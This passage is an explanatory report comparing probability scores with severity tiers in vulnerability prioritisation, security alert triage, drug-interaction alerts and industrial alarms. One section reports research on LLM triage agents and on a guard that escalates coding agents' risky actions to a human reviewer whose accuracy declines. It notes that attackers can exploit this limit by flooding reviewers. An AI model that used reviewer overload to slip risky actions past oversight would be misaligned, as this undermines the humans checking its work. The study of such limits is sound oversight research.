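FIRST publishes a percentile with each probability, which gives the share of vulnerabilities that score no higher. Romanosky and Jacobs reported in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* that in March 2022 a vulnerability with a 10% chance of exploitation was at about the 88th percentile. A reader who mistook the percentile for the probability would have overstated the chance of exploitation almost ninefold, while one who saw only the 10% might have dismissed a vulnerability that ranked above nearly nine-tenths of the others.

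The two are also easy to mix up in software, because the data feed gives both as decimals between 0 and 1. *EPSS Models*, Empirical Security's documentation for its own feed, uses the same sample value, 0.9713943314711305, for both fields.

Only the EPSS probability, not the percentile, can be used to calculate expected loss. If attacks on every vulnerability doubled, the probabilities should roughly double, but the percentiles would stay the same. Percentiles also depend on the comparison group, so a vulnerability's percentile changes if a company recalculates it for the software it uses. Romanosky and Jacobs recommend giving the probability first and the percentile after it, as in "15.3% (92nd)".

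Probabilities can also be combined. If a laptop has 50 vulnerabilities, each with a score of 0.01, and exploitation of one is independent of the others, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere in the world is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Romanosky and Jacobs suggest this calculation for estimating the threat to a laptop or a whole network, but the chance of an attack on that particular laptop is presumably far smaller.

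They also considered labels such as "low" and "critical", and decided against them. Labels save mental effort, but no cut-off suits every user, and any cut-off separates some scores that are almost equal. CVSS, for example, rates 8.9 as "high" and 9.0 as "critical".

### Estimating past exploitation

EPSS does not use past exploitation as an input, because including it made the model give too much weight to old attacks and become worse at predicting new ones. An attack last month therefore does not by itself raise a vulnerability's score. The EPSS documentation advises users who have evidence of exploitation to go by that evidence instead of the score.

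Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, conclude that EPSS is not enough on its own for setting priorities. KEV lists record known attacks, but they may be incomplete. The authors therefore propose a new measure, LEV, which uses a vulnerability's old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. It treats each 30-day period as a separate chance of exploitation:

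LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score at the start of the first period, p₂ the score at the start of the second, and so on. If the last period is incomplete, its score shrinks in proportion. In one example, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but 20 periods of mostly small scores gave it a LEV of 0.70.

LEV can overestimate past exploitation, though Mell and Spring treat it as a lower bound. They reason that a vulnerability attackers have used before is more likely to be used again than its EPSS score suggests. But suppose 100 vulnerabilities have identical inputs to the EPSS model, and attackers exploit the same five every month and never exploit the other 95. A score of 0.05 for each is perfectly calibrated. After 20 months, the formula gives each a LEV of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, which implies about 64 exploited vulnerabilities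 when there were only five.

Real attacks are less regular than that, and Mell and Spring state that the formula's margin of error is unknown. NIST asked companies with exploitation data to help measure it. For vulnerabilities published since February 2022, LEV implies that attackers have exploited 4.7%, close to an earlier estimate of 5%. For all vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, it implies 14.6%. Mell and Spring warn that the older scores are less accurate. Repeated attacks on the same vulnerabilities could also inflate the total.

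LEV also can't replace a list of known attacks. Even with a cut-off as low as 0.1, it identified at most 60% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue. Mell and Spring suggest combining all three sources by giving every vulnerability in a KEV list a value of 1 and every other vulnerability the higher of its EPSS and LEV values.

### "Decisions are not numbers"

In its case for SSVC, CERT/CC argues that "Decisions are not numbers" but actions an organisation can take, such as installing a patch tonight or waiting for the next scheduled update. It accepts that a number can sometimes settle a decision, as when parents take a child with a temperature of 40.5°C straight to hospital. But it considers numbers more useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure, and it thinks vulnerability management does not yet meet either condition.

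A thermometer meets both conditions. CVSS does less well on the second, since trained evaluators often answer its questions differently. CERT/CC's argument is weaker against EPSS, whose developers have monthly data on exploitation and count it the same way for every vulnerability. Both conditions now largely hold for exploitation of products that the sensors cover, but not for the damage an attack would do to a particular organisation, which SSVC also considers.

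CERT/CC's *Related Vulnerability Management Systems* also objects that EPSS's training data are proprietary and that a machine-learning model's output can't be explained in terms a person can follow. An SSVC result, like a CVSS vector string, shows the answers that produced it. CERT/CC provides separate trees for organisations that write patches and organisations that install them, because they face different decisions.

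### One vulnerability through CISA's tree

CISA has its own version of SSVC for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. In its guide, CISA (2022) sets out four decision points:

- Exploitation: whether there is no known exploit, a public proof of concept (a published or well-known method of attack), or reliable evidence of active attacks.
- Automatable: whether an attacker can reliably automate the steps from finding a target to breaking in.
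- Technical impact: whether an attacker gains partial or total control of the vulnerable software.
- Mission and well-being: low, medium or high, depending on how far essential functions rely on the software and how badly people could suffer.

There is no "unknown" option, so CISA assumes the most reasonable answer based on past events. The 36 possible combinations of answers each lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the vulnerability within the standard update schedule. "Track*" has the same schedule but may call for closer monitoring. "Attend" involves supervisors and a faster fix, and "Act" involves the organisation's leaders and a fix as soon as possible.

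CVE-2017-5638 is a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. It let remote attackers run commands on a server by sending it specially written headers, and they were doing so in March 2017. Its CVSS score is 10.0. CISA's guide suggests that a flaw of this kind is automatable if the attacker doesn't have to log in, as was the case here, and its technical impact is total. The outcome then depends on the other two answers:

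| Exploitation | Low mission and well-being impact | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Attend | Act | Act |

Suppose an organisation uses Struts on a server that supports its essential functions, but a failure would do little harm to the public, so the impact is medium. The outcome would be Track at first and Track* once someone published a method of attack. When real attacks began, it would skip Attend and become Act. For an organisation with a high impact, the outcome would have started at Attend. The CVSS score would be 10.0 in all nine cells.

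SSVC can also rank flaws in the opposite order from CVSS. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a trial of an early version of SSVC. A flaw that let an attacker trigger a dose from an insulin pump had a CVSS score of 5.3, but SSVC put it in "Out-of-Cycle", the second most urgent of its original four categories. A flaw in treasury software with a CVSS score of 8.8 went into "Scheduled", one category lower.

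### Do analysts reach the same answer?

The same trial tested whether analysts agree. Six analysts, five of whom had written SSVC, used the same information sheets to assess nine vulnerabilities from the point of view of both a software supplier and an organisation that uses the software. They then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers before anyone calculated the agreement.

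CERT/CC measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The values for the main decision points and for the outcomes were:

| Question or outcome | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.480 |
| Impact on the mission | 0.146 |
| Impact on safety | 0.122 |
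| Final category, as a user of the software | 0.295 |
| Final category, as its supplier | 0.226 |

If 40% of pairs of analysts would agree by chance, a kappa of 0.295 means that about 58% agreed (0.4 + 0.295 × 0.6). In at least one case, two analysts playing the role of the software's user reached results two categories apart on a four-category scale.

The analysts mostly agreed about what attackers were doing and what control a flaw would give them. They disagreed about the consequences for the organisation and for people's safety, which a general score such as EPSS leaves out. Replacing numbers with words therefore did not meet CERT/CC's own condition that people agree on how to measure.

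These results are only weak evidence about SSVC today. The test covered only nine vulnerabilities, so a few different answers could have changed the figures considerably, and kappa counts a disagreement of one step the same as a disagreement of four. CERT/CC expected that the analysts' shared background had inflated their agreement. It then made about ten changes, including clearer definitions and advice on judging the impact on safety and the mission, which may have improved agreement, but it did not repeat the test. CISA's tree also uses different questions about consequences.

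### What each system leaves out

Each organisation has to decide for itself how to act on an EPSS score. A score of 0.02 could justify an emergency patch on a system that controls a hospital's insulin pumps but not on a server that displays the canteen menu. To find the right cut-off, an organisation needs to estimate how much harm a successful attack would do and how much effort a fix would take, and EPSS provides neither estimate.

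Hellsten and colleagues met this problem when they applied several scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. EPSS scores for substation equipment are very low, which they attribute to the difficulty of making money from such attacks. They extended the forecast to a year by assuming that the score would stay the same and treating each month as independent. This turns a 30-day score of 0.001 into about 0.012. Even a 1.2% chance could matter to an operator whose failure would leave a region without electricity, but the score doesn't take those consequences into account.

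SSVC does lead to an action, but someone has already decided which action each combination of facts deserves. In CISA's tree, 18 of the 36 combinations lead to Track. One is a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and that gives them total control, if they can't automate the attack and its impact on mission and well-being is low. It gets the same outcome as a flaw that has no known exploit and would give attackers only partial control. An organisation with plenty of staff might well want to fix the first sooner.

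CISA tells analysts to record whether a fix exists and how difficult it is to install, but this doesn't change the vulnerability's priority either. A vulnerability whose patch shuts down a water plant for a day gets the same category as an otherwise identical one whose patch installs automatically overnight. Organisations can write their own trees to account for the difficulty and disruption of patching, but they then have to defend the judgements in them.

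SSVC also doesn't rank the vulnerabilities within a category. If a team has 40 vulnerabilities marked "Act" and can fix ten today, it can't use the label to choose which ten. Adding questions to the tree would not necessarily help. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* notes that an early tree had 225 combinations of answers for four outcomes, so analysts gathered evidence for fine distinctions that didn't change the decision.

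Koscinski and colleagues compared EPSS, SSVC, CVSS and a fourth system, the Exploitability Index, on 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Hellsten and colleagues report that only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. SSVC, CVSS and the Exploitability Index put too many vulnerabilities in their high-priority categories, while EPSS flagged very few. The systems measure different things, so their weak agreement is not in itself a fault. The top-100 comparison also suits SSVC poorly, because SSVC has only four categories and its top 100 depends on how someone breaks the ties within them.

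### A score inside and a category outside

EPSS can help answer SSVC's question about exploitation. CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points* agrees with the developers of EPSS that a data provider should publish the probability without labels, to avoid losing information early. But it argues that labels are useful to someone who has to choose among a few actions.

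Its example starts from what people know about attacks on a vulnerability, and then adjusts the answer:

- If the vulnerability is in CISA's catalogue or its EPSS score is above 0.9, the answer is "active".
- If the score is between 0.75 and 0.9, the answer moves up one level, from "none" to "public proof of concept" or from there to "active".
- If the score is between 0.55 and 0.75, only "public proof of concept" moves up to "active".
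- Below 0.55, the score has no effect.

Under these rules, a small change in the EPSS score can greatly change the decision from CISA's tree. Suppose a vulnerability like the one in Struts has a public proof of concept, no known attacks and a medium impact. The decision is Track* at an EPSS score of 0.54 and Act at 0.56. Scores change often enough to make such jumps a practical concern. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis by Tan and colleagues in which the EPSS scores of an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed each day.

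The rules also depart from CISA's definition of exploitation, which explicitly covers only what has already happened, not predictions. An analyst who marks a vulnerability as "active" because of a forecast should record the reason, or a colleague may look for an attack that never took place.

A bigger weakness is that the example ignores most of the EPSS scale. In 2022, about 88% of vulnerabilities scored below 0.1. In the 2024 figures, a cut-off of 0.1 caught 80% of exploited vulnerabilities, while a cut-off of 0.6 caught about 60%. A rule that starts at 0.55 treats scores of 0.001 and 0.5 alike and misses many of the vulnerabilities that EPSS could have identified. CERT/CC lets users choose other boundaries, and an organisation that stands to lose a lot from an attack would need much lower ones.

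In CERT/CC's *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier*, the EPSS score instead adjusts the final category. A vulnerability whose EPSS percentile is in the top quarter moves up two categories, for example from "Defer" to "Out-of-Cycle". CERT/CC warns against adopting these particular rules, since they could raise the priority of half of all vulnerabilities. The rules also show the danger of confusing percentiles with probabilities, because a vulnerability could move up two categories despite a small chance of exploitation. On the 2022 figures, that chance was less than 10% for a vulnerability at the 75th percentile.

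EPSS can also rank vulnerabilities within an SSVC category. CERT/CC doesn't usually recommend this, but suggests using the raw EPSS probability for teams that want to do it. The team with 40 vulnerabilities marked "Act" could then start with the ten most likely to be exploited. This order wouldn't account for differences in harm, so a vulnerability that could cause deaths might come after one that could only interrupt a service.

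The company with the email assistant could divide the work in a similar way. The detector's maker would report the probability of an attack. The company would combine that probability with what it knows about the assistant, such as whether it can send files or approve payments, and use its own table to decide whether to allow, review or block the message. It would have to check its cut-offs whenever the maker retrained the detector, because the same score might then select a different share of messages, as happened with EPSS version 4.

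## Security operations centres: alert queues and fatigued reviewers

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's network and computers for attacks. Its analysts spend much of their time on triage, deciding which alerts need attention and what to do with each one. Unlike the reviewer in the email assistant example, who was always right and cost the same for every message, SOC analysts make mistakes, and many have more alerts than they can read.

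### How an alert gets its label

Most alerts start with a detection rule, which describes a suspicious pattern such as a burst of failed logins. When activity on the network matches the rule, a security tool raises an alert and sends it to a central system that collects alerts and logs from many tools. A first-line analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so if an analyst closes an alert about a real attack by mistake, the attack can continue unnoticed.

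According to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), the person who writes a detection rule usually sets its severity label. In Sigma, a widely used rule format, the writer chooses one of five tiers, from informational to critical. Every alert from that rule then has the same tier, whether an attacker or a forgetful employee typed the wrong passwords. Like a CVSS score, the label does not reflect the network where the alert occurs. Some SOCs correct for this by adding points when an alert concerns an important machine.

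Analysts can sort the queue by time, by severity or by a risk score that software calculates from several features. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey in which 47% of practitioners said they processed alerts according to the severity rating and 58% said they relied on their knowledge of what was normal on the network.

### What "99% false positives" refers to

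Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people and then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. The figure in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate for one SOC: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Estimates in the survey varied widely. One participant found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

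The interviews also showed that most of these "false positives" were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches its pattern but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, since the same words might appear in a real attack.

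This distinction helps to explain why analysts in an earlier interview study had not considered false positives a major problem. The tools were applying their rules correctly. The distinction also limits what a better score or label can achieve. The furniture order matches the rule perfectly, and a successful attack on the database would be severe, so a detector that uses only the rule could reasonably give the order a high score or a "critical" label. To recognise the false alarm, the analyst needs to know what the customer sells.

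Several interviewees distrusted alarms that commercial products raised without explanation. One said he could not have "really high respect" for such an alarm. Analysts had more respect for alarms from rules they had written themselves for the network they were watching. These comments were about alarms as a whole, not specifically their severity labels, but an analyst who can't see why a product raised an alarm also has little basis for checking its label.

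A "high" label doesn't guarantee a response. Before the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, a new malware detector raised a high-risk alarm. The company's Bangalore SOC passed it on to its Minneapolis SOC, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Interviewees described the opposite pressure in SOCs that work for outside customers, where analysts pass on many doubtful alarms because they fear fines or looking incompetent.

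### Too many alerts

Analysts may be overloaded because they have more alerts than they have time to review, which a higher threshold fixes by removing the least suspicious ones. The alerts may also look so alike that analysts can't tell where to start, in which case tiers may help. A 2025 survey of research on alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues covers remedies for both problems. According to Uetz and colleagues, the survey divides the field into automation, such as filtering and prioritising alerts; augmentation, such as visualising and explaining them; and collaboration between analysts and software that learns from them.

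The most detailed count of alerts comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre with a nine-person SOC. For the alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, they also looked for the causes:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
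| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not of attacks. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server through a database account that had no password, setting off 1,101 alerts. If that count and the total of 1,114 use the same definition, all other successful attacks in those 20 months produced only 13 alerts among 14.4 million. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 could not be detected from the network alerts, so changing the threshold or the labels would not have helped with those.

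The centre's network automatically blocked the senders behind about 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 13,800 a day. According to *SherAgent* (2026), an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At that rate, nine people working eight hours each could investigate 216 to 432 alerts a day, or at most about 3% of the remainder. Most alerts take less time, but the team could not have examined them all closely.

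Other SOCs receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day, but notes that no standard benchmark exists. The research centre's network was also unusually open because scientists elsewhere needed to use its computers.

A few badly designed rules can cause much of the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examined about 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days. The SOC reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts, though it counted only attacks in which at least one step succeeded. A minority of the rules produced most of the alerts. Rules caused more unnecessary work if they did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones or had no limit on how often they could fire.

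Many detection rules either match or don't, so they have no score threshold to raise. A SOC can turn off a noisy rule or write an exception for the harmless activity that triggers it. These exceptions accumulate and persist in rule collections, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Each exception shortens the queue but may also hide a later attack that resembles the excluded activity.

Long queues are better documented than alert fatigue itself. Alahmadi and colleagues recorded what analysts thought of their alarms, and Yang and colleagues counted alerts, but neither group measured how an analyst's accuracy changes over a shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue with several measures, including the false-positive rate and the decline in decision quality. Under this definition, a SOC has alert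 fatigue if any one measure exceeds its tolerance, so a high false-positive rate is enough even if analysts' decisions have not worsened.

### Alerts that look alike

Of the 1,101 alerts from the break-in of November 2021, 1,069 were for attempts to log in to a website from the captured server. These would all have had the same severity label, so the labels would not have helped analysts distinguish between them. The number of alerts was much more informative. An average machine on the network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, and this one set off 1,100. The first alert came two minutes after the attacker connected to the server, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until about three and a half hours later.

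Software could merge such alerts into a single item, which would shorten the queue and make the pattern obvious. But merging can discard information. The centre's monitoring tool summarised a scan of 200 machines as one alert and left out the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could initially identify the target for only 52% of the alerts, and they had to search much larger connection logs to identify more.

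Tiers help with similar-looking alerts only if real attacks tend to get higher labels than harmless activity. The most direct test is to count how many low, medium and high alerts turn out to be attacks, but such figures are scarce. *From Hype to ROI* models a SOC with three severity levels, and its authors had to estimate the share of alerts at each level from their own experience. Senior practitioners then reviewed the estimates.

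The closest evidence comes from Uetz and colleagues, who ranked the alerts in eight datasets by severity label and calculated how often a randomly chosen true alert would rank above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.5. Severity labels averaged 0.72, but scores ranged from 0.50 to 1.00 across the datasets. Two datasets scored 0.50, including the only one with activity from a real company's servers, although the attack in it was simulated.

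The researchers also tested a risk score that combined the severity label with four other features, such as how many alerts, and how many different kinds of alert, the same machine had produced around the same time. It averaged 0.92. They then supposed that analysts had time for only the top 10% of the queue, and counted the true alerts they would find in the two datasets where attacks were rarest:

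| Dataset | All alerts | True alerts | Found in random order | Found by severity label | Found by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 4.4 | 28.6 | 43 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 50 |

The results for severity labels are averages, presumably because many alerts share a label and which of them make the top 10% is random. In the second dataset, ranking by label found fewer than three more true alerts than random ordering.

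The combined score did better because it used information that the severity label leaves out, so this result is not evidence that numbers work better than tiers. If a SOC labelled the top 10% of combined scores "high" and the rest "low", its analysts would find the same 43 and 50 true alerts.

Analysts also have to wait about half an hour for the combined score, because it uses alerts from both before and after the one being scored. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity labels. That average may be too pessimistic, because this version did at least as well as the labels on all four datasets that covered several days and fell behind only on the four that covered less than two hours.

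Roelofs et al. (2024) also combined weak alerts, at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model detected all 592 attacks with two false positives. Like the combined risk score, their model shows how much information analysts can lose by judging each alert separately.

### How well people and AI agents triage

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own workplace and asked them to decide whether each alarm indicated a real security problem and explain why. The analysts were right about the alarm 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. So in at least 44% of the answers, the decision was right but the explanation was wrong or imprecise. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms well.

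An analyst who closes a harmless alert for the wrong reason may later close an alert about a real attack for the same reason. Severity labels and scores don't prevent this, because they don't show what caused the alert. The study was small, though, and covered only six cases per person, so it measured how analysts perform on a short exercise, not at the end of a long shift.

AI agents can take over some of the triage, but they make other kinds of mistakes. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. An agent received one alert, searched the logs for related activity, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which made at most three searches and gave its answer in one pass, missed the fewest. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from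 April 2025, so newer models might do considerably better.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Having an agent review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

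The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third makes the final choice. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier designs did. Using the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, or about 229. Roughly 218 of those came from the attack, so human analysts would have received about 11 false alarms.

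The test was easier than these results suggest. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and caused no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the test barely covers the hardest part of an analyst's job, which is telling an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule.

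### A simulated reviewer who tires

People who supervise AI agents can face a similar queue. Some companies pause an agent's riskier actions, such as deleting files or releasing software, until a person approves them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studied how many actions a guard should send to that person.

The guard gave each of 125 actions by coding agents a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, so one author's judgement determined what counted as a mistake.

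Turan also used three language-model personas as reviewers to label the actions. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, the measure that CERT/CC used in its trial of SSVC. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Because the personas were designed to have different attitudes to risk, their level of agreement is weak evidence of how often human reviewers would disagree. The personas' majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

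The guard allowed actions that scored below a threshold and escalated the others to a reviewer. Turan set a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. If the reviewer never tired, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, because the guard could not catch the dangerous actions without also escalating nearly all the safe ones.

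Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. This reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C. Each further review lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. After n reviews, the chance is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th review on.

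If the guard escalates too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through by itself. If it escalates too many, the tired reviewer approves them. The safest escalation rate was between these extremes:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
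| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at all three capacities. However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one could take a break or share the work with a colleague. But real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so they could let more dangerous actions through than the simulation predicts.

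The range of 64% to 72% also depends on the test set, so it should not serve as a general target. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous because they either needed approval or should be blocked. A perfect guard would have escalated exactly those 83. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, the safest escalation rate would probably be much lower.

The general claim that reviews use up limited attention is more plausible than any of the percentages. Attackers can exploit this limit by creating extra work for reviewers.

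A fine-grained score also let the guard's user adjust to the reviewer's capacity in the simulation. When capacity rose from 25 to 50, the safest policy was to escalate ten more of the 125 actions, which the user could do by lowering the threshold. With only three tiers, there might be no boundary at the right point. The simulation can't show whether tiers would help a tired reviewer, because its reviewer becomes less accurate at the same rate whatever the guard displays.

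## Experiments with graded alarms and rounded probabilities

Studies of security teams rarely change only the format of an alert. Research on drug safety, industrial alarms and political forecasting comes closer to isolating the effect of format. Most of it concerns how people respond to tiers, and one large study measures how much rounding reduces the accuracy of probabilities.

### Drug alerts at two hospitals

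Hospital ordering software can alert a doctor who orders a drug that could interact dangerously with another one the patient takes. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts from one year at two academic medical centres. Both centres used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Complying with an alert meant changing the order to avoid the interaction.

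| Severity of the interaction | Compliance with tiered alerts | Compliance with untiered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used a "hard stop" for the most severe interactions, meaning the software refused the order, so the 100% compliance doesn't show that doctors took the top label seriously. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, because doctors could override them at both hospitals but complied almost three times as often at the tiered one.

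Hard stops must also have been rare. Compliance at the tiered hospital was 29% both overall and for moderately severe alerts. If every alert was either a hard stop or moderately severe, hard stops were at most about 1.4% of the total, since a larger share would have raised the overall figure to 30%.

The label may not have caused the difference, however. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide about the same results, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. A hospital could get that benefit without showing anyone a tier, by using a hidden score to choose which alerts interrupt. The two hospitals may also have differed in staff, patients or ordering software, because nobody assigned the formats at random.

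Later evidence is less encouraging. Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts* (2009) describes a study of 2,872 clinicians in outpatient practices in three US states, who wrote 3.5 million electronic prescriptions in nine months. About 231,000 of these prescriptions (6.6%) set off an alert. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a high-severity rating made these clinicians only slightly more likely to accept an alert.

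*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Many of the overrides were probably reasonable. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the ones they reviewed. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused almost half the alerts, and the software ignored relevant facts about individual patients.

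Hospitals can try to improve their severity tiers. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a panel at one medical centre that reviewed the 201 most frequent alerts and lowered the severity of 99. Another centre stopped showing alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the share of orders triggering any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but alert acceptance, which had been 5.3%, stayed low.

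*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* still describes tiering as one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but reports no consensus on the number of levels. The US Veterans Administration uses two, and others have suggested five.

### Alarms that show how likely a problem is

An ordinary alarm has two states, on and off. Designers usually set its threshold low so that it misses very little, but this produces many false alarms, and operators start to ignore it. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has extra levels to show how likely it is that a problem is real. They tested it on just four people and found a benefit only when the workload was high.

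In a larger experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had 60 people operate a simulated chemical plant. One task was to order chemicals, which required some subtraction. Meanwhile, a new container of the finished product arrived every eight seconds, and an alarm system judged whether it was faulty. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order. They lost 2 points for each faulty container they failed to repair and for each good one they repaired.

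Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. Half the participants saw every alert as a red alarm, and 43% of these alarms were correct. The others saw 16 red alarms, 88% of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of them correct. Participants who saw only red alarms repaired the container after about 67% of them. Those who saw both kinds of alert repaired it after 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall.

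These response rates suggest that the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. If participants couldn't tell which alerts of the same colour were correct, both groups would have repaired about 19 of the 29 faulty containers that set off an alert. But the first group would have repaired about 26 good containers and the second only about 13.

This result assumes that misses and false alarms are equally harmful. If a miss were five times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the threshold for acting would be a probability of 0.17. Amber warnings were correct 29% of the time, so participants should then have responded to all of them, but they ignored more than two-thirds. A tier called "warning" can lead people to ignore alerts they should act on.

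Some participants could also click a button to check whether a container was faulty, much as a security analyst can search the logs before deciding. With the ordinary alarm, they checked 92% of alerts. With the likelihood alarm, they checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and repaired the container without checking for the other red alarms. The two groups made equally few mistakes, but those with the likelihood alarm completed more orders because the extra tier helped them tell which checks they could skip.

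Four experiments on cockpit displays in Colcombe's dissertation gave a different result. People did a tracking or memory task while an alarm warned of nearby aircraft. Lowering the alarm threshold produced more false alarms and worse performance on the tracking or memory task, and three-level alerts did not reduce this decline in performance.

### Four levels treated as two

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether four alarm levels are better than two or three. They used the same simulated plant, with 44 students who did not have the option to check. All three systems again raised 68 alerts per 100 containers.

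| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share correct | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with two. The extra levels reduced unnecessary repairs but did not significantly change the number of missed faults or correct orders. Participants with four levels responded to most red and amber alerts and ignored nearly all yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that people were treating the four levels as two, and that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well.

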